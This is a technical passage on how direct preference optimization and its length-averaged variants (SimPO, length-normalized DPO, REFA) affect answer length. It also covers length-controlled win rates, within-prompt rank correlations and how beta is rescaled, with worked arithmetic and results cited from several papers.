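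In a dialogue run with beta at 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first 10% of an epoch (one pass through the data). The win rate judged by GPT-4 also peaked in that period, while answers kept getting longer. Runs with a smaller beta, which allows more drift from the reference model, produced longer answers. However, length correlated only weakly with KL divergence from the reference model across runs, so drift alone doesn't explain it.

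In other experiments, answers often grew longer, but far from always. Lengths in the table are average tokens per answer, before and after plain DPO.

| Starting model | Test prompts | Before | After | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B-SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 262 | 372 | +42% | Lu and colleagues |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 421 | 422 | 0% | Lu and colleagues |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 326 | 393 | +21% | Liu and colleagues |
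| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 373 | 437 | +17% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | MT-Bench | 359 | 321 | −11% | Liu and colleagues |
| Model with supervised training only | ArenaHard | 1,254 | 921 | −27% | Huang and colleagues |
| Instruct model | ArenaHard | 580 | 533 | −8% | Huang and colleagues |

Lu and colleagues attribute the stable length of Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers to the thorough training the model had already received. Liu and colleagues also trained this model on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 pairs, but its answers became a fifth longer. The two teams' figures for the starting model differ by almost 100 tokens, so their generation settings or counting rules probably differed. The Qwen2 model's answers became longer on one set of prompts and shorter on another, so a single benchmark is a poor basis for judging whether a run lengthened or shortened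 a model's answers.

Labels that strongly favour short answers can reverse the effect. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes training with short chosen responses and long rejected ones. Plain DPO cut the model's average answer from 28 words to 15, because making the long responses less likely also made the model less likely to give reasons. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) reports opposite length trends on two datasets, most clearly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

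### Scores on the model's own answers

Park and colleagues also examined how the implicit reward relates to length. The two showed little or no correlation on the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on answers written by the trained policies. They take this as evidence that the excess length comes from responses unlike those the judges compared.

Part of the pattern follows from the arithmetic, whatever the judges preferred. When the policy writes the text, it picks tokens in proportion to its own probabilities, so it picks the tokens it has come to favour more often. The expected log-ratio at each position is then a KL divergence, which is never negative:

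$$\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)} \;\ge\; 0$$

If the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives each 0.5, the expected log-ratio per token is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.02. The expected sum is then about 2 for an answer of 100 such tokens and about 6 for an answer of 300, even if the two answers are equally good.

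When the reference model writes the text instead, the expectation is 0.5 × 0.182 − 0.5 × 0.223, or about −0.02 per token, and length counts against a response. So the same policy and the same formula can favour long answers in one set of texts and short answers in another. (The guarantee holds for tokens drawn from the unmodified probabilities. Sampling settings that make a model pick likely tokens more often can change the figure.)

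*LaSeR* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, sampled 32 solutions to one competition problem from a trained model and tracked the summed log-ratio of that model to its base version, token by token. The sum rose with the number of tokens in every solution, right or wrong. Because wrong solutions to reasoning problems tend to be longer, the paper concluded that the sum doesn't reliably indicate which solution is better.

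In ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, this effect distorts measurements but not training, since the policy's own answers never enter the loss. It affects training when the implicit reward is used to choose new training pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method, called DICE. A model already trained with DPO writes 16 answers to each prompt. The answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards become the chosen and rejected responses for another round of DPO.

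Without correction, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each character from the reward before ranking the answers, and searched for the penalty that brought the average length difference closest to zero. With a penalty of 0.023 per character, the winning answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the losing ones.

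DICE turns a scoring artifact into label bias, because the next round of training treats the longer answers as preferred even though no judge chose them. The artifact accounts for only part of the 1,031 characters, because the implicit reward also reflects the judgments in the original training data, and some longer answers may be better.

### Separating the labels from the scoring

Lu and colleagues kept the labels fixed and changed the scoring, a comparison that Park and colleagues' work lacks. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT separately on two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one where the chosen response was always longer and one where it was always shorter. They then repeated the training with SamPO, their corrected score, which sums over an equal number of randomly sampled tokens from each response. The figures are averages over five benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 49.69.

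| Training pairs | Plain DPO | Same pairs and labels, equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 |

The 10.4-point gap between the two halves under plain DPO doesn't measure the scoring artifact, because the halves contain different prompts and their preferred responses won for different reasons. A short response may win because the long one was wrong or rambling, and the model may learn something different from such pairs whichever score is used.

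The comparison across a row is more informative because the pairs and labels stay the same. Rescoring raised the result from training on the shorter-chosen half by 9.1 points and left the result from the longer-chosen half almost unchanged. Most of the damage from training on the shorter-chosen half therefore depended on the score. Plain DPO on that half cut the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, from 37.17 to 6.00, but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than a point.

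Even this comparison changes more than the dependence on length, because sampling tokens also discards part of the longer response and shrinks the typical margin, which has its own effects. Lu and colleagues report benchmark accuracy for the halves but not output lengths. Their experiment therefore shows that plain summing can do harm with the labels held fixed, but not how much of a model's wordiness comes from summing. Meng, Xia and Chen's ablation of averaging in SimPO similarly holds the labels fixed.

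The opposite design keeps the score fixed and changes the labels. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares two ways of labelling responses. One assumes the larger model wrote the better response, and the other asks GPT-4o to judge. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average, which suggests that the extra length came from the labels.

Balancing the labels by length doesn't always help. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes building a company's in-house assistant. DPO raised the average answer length from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on a Russian benchmark, and rebalancing the training set toward shorter chosen answers had a negligible effect. This suggests that the gap in average length between chosen and rejected answers was not the main cause, although the project's reward model favoured verbose answers and may have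 passed on that preference in other ways.

A team that needs to know its own sources of length preference can train four models from the same starting point:

| | Original labels | Labels corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summed score | Run A | Run B |
| Score corrected for length | Run C | Run D |

A minus B is the effect of the labels under the summed score, and A minus C is the effect of the score under the original labels. The two effects need not add up to A minus D, because the summed score multiplies a length difference that comes from the labels. If B and C are both close to D, correcting either the labels or the score is enough, and the growth can't be meaningfully divided between them. Repeating each run with a few random seeds shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

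### Raw and length-controlled win rates

A win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline model's answer. If the judge likes long answers, training that only adds words will raise the win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the effect by asking one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed. Its raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed.

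The length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would be if both answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, in which the probability of preferring model $m$ to baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\text{len}_m-\text{len}_b}{\text{sd}}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for general quality, and the last term allows for prompts that suit one model better than the other. In the middle term, $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect and sd is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because tanh levels off, a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. Setting the middle term to zero and averaging over the benchmark's 805 prompts gives the controlled rate. If two models are equally good and $\phi$ is 1, a model whose answers are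 one standard deviation longer has a raw win rate of 68% and a controlled rate of 50%.

With this correction, the GPT-4 model's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is weaker for some models. When Claude 2.1 was asked for detail instead of concision, its score rose from 9.2% to 24.4% on the raw measure and from 18.2% to 30.3% on the controlled one. Part of that rise may reflect better answers, since a detailed answer can contain more of what the user needs.

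The two rates can rank the same models differently, as they did in the DICE experiments. The figures below come from Zephyr-7B runs in which half the training pairs were new and half came from the original data.

| Length penalty when choosing pairs | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.08% | 15.92% | 2,600 |
| 0.023 | 17.67% | 19.03% | 1,848 |
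| 0.046 | 10.80% | 14.91% | 1,185 |

The penalty of 0.023 lowered the raw rate but clearly raised the controlled rate. Doubling the penalty lowered both rates, which suggests that the larger penalty removed useful content. A report of a training run should therefore give both rates and the average length.

A length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers but doesn't change the trained model, so a model can score well and still write twice as much as users want. The correction also relies on a regression that may fit poorly when one model's answers are nearly always longer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an alternative called AdapAlpaca, which matches the lengths of the test and reference answers before the judge compares them.

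### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether longer responses tend to get higher scores, without assuming a straight-line relation. It replaces each length and each score by its rank and ranges from −1 (longest always lowest) to 1 (longest always highest). If there are no ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between response $i$'s two ranks and $N$ is the number of responses. Suppose four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens have rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. Their length ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and their reward ranks 1, 3, 2 and 4. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 0.8.

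*One Bias After Another* (2026) applies the measure to reward models on a public benchmark. One 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.369 (95% confidence interval 0.350 to 0.389). A correction meant to remove length bias raised the correlation to 0.441 on this benchmark, which was not part of the data used to build the correction.

The correlation between length and score should be calculated among answers to the same prompt. This is mathematically necessary for the implicit reward, because the derivation determines rewards only up to the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which differs between prompts, so pooling prompts adds unknown offsets to the scores. One way is to sample, say, 16 answers to each prompt, compute the correlation for each prompt, and average the results.

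Pooling can also hide a bias in ordinary reward models. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. The correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the four strongest reward models all ended with negative correlations, three of them further from zero than before the correction.

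Longer answers may be better, so a positive correlation between length and score does not prove bias. The implicit reward also tends to rise with length on a policy's own answers, for the arithmetical reason given above. Computing the correlation separately on answers from the policy, the reference model and a third model shows how much it depends on which model wrote them.

### A procedure for a training run

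Sampling answers from the starting model on the test prompts and recording their lengths can reveal length problems that exist before training. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded the requested length range in 744 of 800 outputs before any task-specific training. In the project's preference pairs, chosen responses were only 0.056 words longer on average, so neither the labels nor the scoring could have caused the original problem.

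The next step is to compute the token difference $n_w - n_l$ for every pair, using the same mask as the loss, and to report its mean, median and standard deviation, along with the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. The averages alone are not enough because the summed score depends on the difference within each pair, which can be hundreds of tokens even when chosen and rejected responses have nearly equal average lengths. Breaking these figures down by task type shows whether longer responses are preferred only on tasks that need them.

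If a model supplies the labels, edited responses can test how length affects its choices. *Judging the Judges* (2026) pads answers with filler to test whether a judge prefers length for its own sake, and cuts answers short to test whether it detects missing content. Three of the judges preferred the padded versions, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, and also picked the complete answer over the cut one in 88% to 100% of cases. A Claude model slightly preferred the unpadded versions, with a score of −0.12, and picked the complete answer 96% of the time. Both tests are necessary because a judge that simply prefers longer text would also pick the complete answer over the cut one.

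To measure the effect of length during training, one can log the average log-ratio per token separately for chosen and rejected responses, log the two parts of the margin from the formula above, and plot the loss and the pair weight separately for longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs. If the length part supplies most of the margin, or one group's weight falls much faster than the other's, length is driving the updates. A fixed set of held-out pairs gives a cleaner reading than the current batch. Sampling answers at several points within the first tenth of an epoch is also useful, since Park and colleagues saw most of the early growth there.

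It helps to compare the trained model's output lengths with the starting model's on at least two kinds of prompt, and to look at the whole distribution as well as the average, because a few runaway answers can make the average large. In the *Style-Debiased DPO* experiments, a model trained with a corrected version of DPO wrote some answers of more than 1,000 words, and in a sample of 300 of these, 95% of the sentences were repeats of one or two others. When answers repeat like this, it makes sense to check the end token before changing the length correction.

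The results should include the raw and length-controlled win rates, the rank correlation within prompts, and a few measures unrelated to length. Lamparth and colleagues show why the unrelated measures matter. In reinforcement learning with a reward model, they added a length penalty that cut answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average. Accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a team that checked only that benchmark and the average length would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

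## Dividing the score by length

Dividing the summed score by the number of tokens is one way to stop a response's length from multiplying its score. It also changes how much each token counts, what beta means and which policy training aims for, so differences between a run that uses sums and one that uses averages may not come only from how they treat length.

### The two averaged losses

Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and divides each response's log-ratio by that response's own token count:

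$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar a_w-\bar a_l)\big), \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the log-ratio of a response's $t$-th token, and $\bar a$ is the average over the response.

In the earlier example, training raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01 in two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 300. The summed score put the longer response ahead by 0.2. The average increase is 0.01 for both, so the margin is zero.

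SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues proposed, drops the reference model and averages plain log-probabilities. It also subtracts a constant, gamma, called the target margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Suppose the chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.9 per token and the rejected one −1.1, with beta at 2 and gamma at 1. The margin is beta times the difference, or 0.4. Subtracting gamma leaves −0.6, so the pair has a weight of 0.65 in the update even though the model already ranks it correctly. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the margin reaches gamma, and it falls slowly after that, so pairs with margins above gamma still affect the update.

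Because SimPO needs no reference model, it ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory. Meng and colleagues also argue that training should optimize average log-probability because it is close to the quantity that guides text generation. The connection is loose, since some search procedures rank candidate texts by average log-probability, but the models in SimPO's AlpacaEval 2.0 tests sampled one token at a time. The experimental results are a better reason than this argument to take the method seriously.

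### How much each token counts

In DPO, every token's log-probability enters the gradient with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Averaging divides this weight by the length of the response. The table shows the weights at the first update, when $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5.

| Score | Each token of a 100-token response | Each token of a 300-token response | Total for 100 tokens | Total for 300 tokens |
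|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed, beta 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 15 |
| Averaged, beta 15 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Summing counts all tokens equally, so the longer response gets three times the total weight. Averaging gives both responses the same total weight, so each token of the shorter one counts three times as much. This becomes a problem with very short responses. Each of the three tokens in "Yes." would have a weight of 2.5, fifty times its weight under the sum. In a dataset that mixes one-word answers with essays, the one-word answers would have a very large effect on individual token probabilities.

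Averaging also reduces the effect of decisive tokens in long responses. Suppose two 1,000-token solutions to a maths problem differ in a single digit, and training has cut the wrong digit's probability to a tenth of its former value. This lowers the token's log-ratio by 2.303. The summed margin grows by 0.23 at a beta of 0.1, but the averaged margin grows by only 0.035 at a beta of 15. A beta of 100 would restore the 0.23 but make the loss far too sensitive for the short pairs in the same dataset.

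It is tempting to call the average "length-invariant", but it is invariant to only one kind of added length. If the extra tokens have the same log-ratio as the rest, the average stays put and the sum grows. If the extra tokens are neutral, with log-ratios of zero, the sum stays put and the average moves toward zero. Take 100 tokens with a log-ratio of 0.02 each and append 100 neutral ones: the average falls from 0.02 to 0.01. If the first 100 tokens had log-ratios of −0.02, the same padding would raise the average from −0.02 to −0.01. So padding lowers the score of a response that training has made likelier and raises the score of one that training has made less likely. Which behavior is preferable depends on what the extra tokens in the data look like. (The divisor counts tokens, not words, so it also varies between languages for the same content.)

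### Rescaling beta

A beta that works for sums is far too small for averages. To keep the same margin for two responses of $L$ tokens each, the new beta has to be $L$ times the old one:

$$\beta_{\text{averaged}} = \beta_{\text{summed}} \times L$$

For typical responses of 150 tokens, a beta of 0.1 on summed scores corresponds to a beta of 15 on averaged scores. If beta stays at 0.1, the loss will hardly move from 0.693. Suppose the chosen response's average log-ratio is ahead by 0.1 per token, which is a large difference. The margin would be 0.01 and the pair's weight 0.4975, barely below its starting value of 0.5. At a beta of 15, the margin would be 1.5 and the weight 0.18. The lower beta also shrinks the gradients, but AdamW, the usual optimizer, largely compensates by scaling its steps to the recent size of the gradients. The policy therefore keeps moving, without the falling weights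 that normally slow it down.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* sets beta for length-averaged scores with a calculation that other teams can copy. It averages the token counts of the two responses in each training pair, then takes the median of these averages across the dataset. The median was 364.5 tokens for HelpSteer3, a public set of human comparisons, and 272 for its predecessor, HelpSteer2. Multiplying these medians by 0.05, the beta used with summed scores, gives betas of 18.225 and 13.6. The calculation uses only training responses, so it doesn't tune beta on the evaluation. According to the paper, this matches the size of the scores but does not produce an equivalent KL penalty.

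For two responses of equal length, averaging the per-token scores is the same as summing them with beta divided by that length. A fixed beta used with averaging therefore corresponds to a different beta for summing at each length.

| Averaged beta | Equivalent at 50 tokens | At 150 tokens | At 500 tokens | At 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
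| 18.225 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.036 | 0.0036 |

Averaging in effect divides beta by the response's length. A smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference model before a pair's weight falls, so averaging constrains the policy more on short pairs than on long ones. *Limite 1B* uses a beta of 5 for a model that solves mathematics problems. Its preference pairs come from two models that reason at length before answering, so many responses probably run to thousands of tokens. At that length, a beta of 5 constrains the policy much less than ordinary DPO usually does. On 50-token chat replies, the same beta would be equivalent to 0.1, a common value in ordinary DPO.

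SimPO's beta isn't comparable with any of these because it multiplies log-probabilities rather than log-ratios. Meng and colleagues used betas from 2.0 to 2.5 and gammas from 0.3 to 1.6 in their main experiments, and later used a beta of 10 with a gamma of 3.

### SimPO's ablation

Meng and colleagues tested the effect of averaging by removing it in two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For Mistral-Base, they trained the raw model on example conversations and then on UltraFeedback's pairs of responses, which other models had written. For Mistral-Instruct, they trained the publicly released chat model on pairs of its own responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 mostly technical prompts.

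| Method | Base, AlpacaEval | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO with sums | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |
| SimPO with gamma at zero | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| Length-normalized DPO | 21.0% | 15.2% | 21.7% | 15.6% |

Replacing the average with a sum hurt SimPO more than removing the target margin did, and left it worse than DPO on AlpacaEval for both Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct. The models trained on sums produced long, repetitive text. On AlpacaEval, Mistral-Base's answers were 26% longer than with averaging, while Mistral-Instruct's were 6% shorter. On Arena-Hard, Mistral-Instruct's answers were 26% longer.

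Training on summed log-probabilities leads to longer answers, even though the sum itself favours short responses, because of how the pairs are weighted. Take responses of 200 and 100 tokens that average −1 per token, with beta at 0.1. If the longer one is chosen, the margin starts at −10 and the pair has a weight of almost exactly 1. If the shorter one is chosen, the margin starts at +10 and the weight is 0.00005. The model learns almost nothing from the second kind of pair, because the chosen response already scores higher just by being shorter. Nearly all the learning comes from pairs in which the longer response won, and these push up the probability of long text. Meng and colleagues' measurements fit this account, since in the model trained on sums, the chosen response had the lower *average* log-probability in pairs where it was the shorter one.

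The ablation probably overstates the value of averaging. With SimPO's usual beta of 2, the margins in this example would be −200 and +200 instead of −10 and +10. A fair test of the sum would need a much smaller beta, and the description of the ablation doesn't mention one. The ablation also gives little evidence about ordinary DPO, because subtracting the reference model's log-probability already removes the starting gap there.

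Meng and colleagues then measured how strongly average log-probability rises with length on held-out responses. The rank correlation was 0.82 for SimPO with sums, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO. The model's correlation before preference training was similar to standard SimPO's, so averaging seems to have preserved an existing pattern that the other scores strengthened. They caution that the correlation does not fully reflect how long a model's own answers are. DPO had a higher correlation than standard SimPO, but SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval were 26% longer than DPO's for Mistral-Base and 21% longer for Mistral-Instruct. They were shorter only for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by 3%.

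### Averaging without the other changes

SimPO differs from DPO in three ways, so its lead over DPO can't be credited to averaging. The last row of the table is more useful because the method it reports differs from DPO only in dividing by length. Averaging raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on Mistral-Base, almost as high as SimPO's. On Mistral-Instruct, it lowered the rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, while SimPO reached 32.1%.

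Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Chosen and rejected responses differed strongly in length in the Mistral-Base pairs but had comparable lengths in the Mistral-Instruct pairs. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests a rule that is easy to apply before training. If chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths, averaging corrects little but still has its side effects. However, two models are weak evidence for a rule. They also differed in how much training they had already received and in the source of the responses, and the choice of beta could have affected either result.

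*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* also compares summing with averaging. It trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 with a margin that grows with how strongly people preferred the chosen response. One version uses summed log-ratios and another uses averaged ones, with the calibrated beta of 18.225. According to a reward model, the summed version beat plain DPO in 58.13% and 54.75% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, and the averaged version did so in 62.00% and 56.56%. Averaging's gains of 3.9 and 1.8 points over summing could be due to chance, since the summed version's 95% intervals extend to 62.88% and 58.19% and each result comes from a single training run. The paper's headline figures of 68.00% and 65.31% also depend on a learned correction for how uncertain each prompt is, which accounts for more of the improvement than averaging does.

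SimPO beat DPO on the same two sets, with 61.00% and 58.94%, and its answers were slightly shorter. But on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4.1, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 15.30%, below DPO's 16.39%. The ranking of the same trained models therefore depends on the benchmark and the judge.

### Ending rejected responses early

In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) raise a concern specific to averaging. They observe that a model's average uncertainty per token tends to fall as a response gets longer. This is probably because later words have more context behind them. They plot the trend on UltraFeedback for the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and conjecture that it holds for some coherent responses.

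They infer from this that the model could take a shortcut. Training is supposed to lower the average log-probability of rejected responses. Shorter responses have lower averages, so the model could meet this goal by cutting bad responses short, without learning what was bad about them.

When the preference pair is fixed, a model doesn't lower its loss on that pair by writing short bad answers. The rejected response is a stored list of tokens, so the length that divides its score is constant. Training can change only the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens.

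A weaker version of the argument survives. Lowering the probability of a rejected response's tokens moves probability to the alternatives at each position, and the end token is one of them. The formula from the section on length can show how much. Consider again a change in the end token's logit that applies equally at all positions, and write $\bar p$ for the end token's average probability across the positions of a response. At the first update of length-normalized DPO, the push on the logit is

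$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left[\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)-\left(\bar p_w-\bar p_l\right)\right]$$

The contributions of the two final end tokens cancel in the summed score but not in the averaged one, because averaging divides each by a different length. With beta at 15, a chosen response of 200 tokens, a rejected one of 100 and $\bar p$ at 0.005 for both, the push on the end token is −0.0375, so stopping becomes less likely. If the lengths are swapped, the push is +0.0375. The summed score gave −0.025 and +0.025 in the same example. Length differences in the labels therefore still affect the end token under averaging, but the pushes cancel at the start of training if the dataset has equal numbers of both kinds of pair.

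SimPO breaks that balance because the uncertainty described earlier affects its starting margins. Suppose a 200-token response has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and a 100-token response has an average of −1.1. With beta at 2 and gamma at 1, the pair has a weight of 0.69 if the longer response is chosen and 0.77 if the shorter one is. Pairs where the shorter response is chosen therefore count for more, and the net push is toward stopping sooner. The effect is small at the first update, and length-normalized DPO doesn't have it, since all its margins start at zero.

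There is some evidence that SimPO can make outputs too short. In Lu and colleagues' tests, its answers on one dialogue dataset averaged just 14.77 tokens. The lack of a reference model may contribute as much as the averaging, because SimPO's loss doesn't directly keep the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues' own SimPO models produced longer answers than DPO models in three of four settings, so very short outputs are a risk to monitor but not the normal result.

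Gupta and colleagues' remedy acts on the end token directly. REFA compares sets of good and bad responses to a prompt using averaged log-probabilities, and adds a penalty for each response:

$$\lambda \; P(\text{end token at the response's last position}) \; \max(0,\; T-|y|)$$

Lambda sets the strength of the penalty, and the target $T$ is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. If a prompt has responses of 100 and 300 tokens, the target is 300 and the longer response has no penalty. The penalty for the shorter one is lambda times 200 times the probability of ending at the 100th token, so training lowers that probability.

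The penalty applies to good responses as well as bad ones, so when a judge picks a concise answer over a rambling one, the penalty makes the model less likely to stop where the concise answer stopped. This replaces one scoring artifact with another that favors longer responses. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, REFA's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 60.29% raw and 52.17% when controlled for length. The eight-point gap suggests that the judge's bias toward long answers contributed to the raw rate. For SimPO on the same model, the raw rate was lower than the length-controlled rate, at 40.5% and 44.7%.

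The shortcut that Gupta and colleagues describe is more plausible when training runs in rounds, as in the iterative training that REFA also supports. If a model starts to end its bad answers early, those short answers enter the next round's data as rejected responses. The lengths are then no longer independent of the policy. (Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which train on freshly sampled answers, have a related problem when they average their loss over each answer.)

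### A different ideal policy

Huang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that averaging optimizes reward per token instead of total reward. A 200-token answer with a total reward of 10 gets 0.05 per token, so it would lose to a 20-token answer with a total reward of 2, which gets 0.1 per token.

They tested the change on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a version of DPO that weights tokens based on how much the model attended to each one while judging the two responses. MT-Bench, in the table below, is a benchmark of 80 questions on which a model grades each answer from 1 to 10.

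| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 60.77% | 58.29% | 7.19 | 52.06% |
| Weighted average | 62.00% | 55.69% | 6.79 | 44.59% |

A poorly calibrated beta doesn't explain the losses. Huang and colleagues raised beta from 0.005 to 2.0, close to the 1.8 that the rule above gives for their average response length of about 361 tokens. The 7.5-point drop on Arena-Hard is substantial, but some of it may come from a judge that favors long answers, since Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length. The answers may have become shorter, which would fit a raw win rate that falls while the length-controlled rate rises. The MT-Bench result deserves less weight because Meng and colleagues found that it separates methods poorly. In Huang and colleagues' other comparisons, SimPO scored below DPO on MT-Bench for both starting models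 but above it on Arena-Hard for both. Huang and colleagues speculate that the change of objective caused the losses, but their experiment doesn't test this.

The theoretical point is also less damaging than it looks. It assumes that the average stands for reward per token. One can instead assume that the judges' choices follow the total reward $r$, as in ordinary DPO, and ask which policy would make the averaged scores match it. The scores only need to match up to a constant $c(x)$ that is the same for every response to the prompt:

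$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y)-c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

As long as there is a maximum length, some value of $c(x)$ makes these probabilities add up to one, and $c(x)$ cancels when the loss compares two responses. On this reading, length-normalized DPO omits no uncomputable term, and it can represent any set of rewards that DPO can.

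Dividing the score by length changes the optimal policy. DPO multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. With averaging, the factor also depends on length, which appears in the exponent. With beta at 15, a response whose reward is 0.5 above $c(x)$ becomes 28 times as probable if it has 100 tokens and about 22,000 times as probable if it has 300. A response that is 0.5 below becomes less probable by the same factors. The change per token is about 3% in every case. Long responses therefore gain more than short ones when their reward is above $c(x)$ and lose more when it is below. Real training stops long before it reaches this optimum, but averaging is still neutral about length only in the score.

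### Defences and recent use

Researchers have also defended averaging on grounds other than benchmark results. Malladi (2024), in the essay *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, argues from first principles that length normalization can help, particularly when a model has labelled the preferences. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, note that ordinary supervised training already averages its loss over tokens, so they build the same averaging into the derivation of the preference loss. Their experiments show a trade-off between answer length and score. This fits Huang and colleagues' results, where averaging helped on the measure that corrects for length and hurt on the ones that don't.

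Limite 1B shows that averaging works at the scale of a full training pipeline. Its preference stage consisted of 140 updates on 128 pairs each. With answers limited to 64,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 77.08% to 80.52% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 70.42% to 76.15% on another competition from February 2025. It fell from 57.16% to 52.25% on BeyondAIME, a harder set, and from 20.08% to 15.39% on research-level problems. The report has no matching run with summed scores, so these results don't show whether averaging works better than summing.

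### When averaging is a sound choice

The case for averaging is strongest when chosen and rejected responses differ a lot in length, the difference has little to do with quality, and few responses are very short. The Mistral-Base experiment is the clearest example of a gain under roughly these conditions. The Mistral-Instruct result is a reason to keep the sum when chosen and rejected responses are already similar in length.

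Keeping the reference model is safer because length-normalized DPO starts with every margin at zero, while SimPO starts with margins that already depend on how predictable each text is. SimPO makes sense if memory is limited or if a trial on the team's own data shows an advantage, but it needs careful tuning. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, its length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 53.7%, but its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. At a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$, the win rate was 38.8% and the maths accuracy was 77.9%. Comparing SimPO with DPO at a single learning rate can therefore make SimPO look better or worse than it is.

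I would not divide the score by length on datasets that mix one-word answers with long ones, or where a single token in a long solution determines which response won.

 
In the first case the short answers dominate individual token probabilities, and in the second the average buries the token that matters.

Whatever the data, a trial comparing summed and averaged scores should calibrate beta separately for each run and use the same labels for both. Averaging does not remove any bias in the labels. The trial should also monitor the end token in the averaged run, because dividing by length gives that token more weight in short responses than in long ones.

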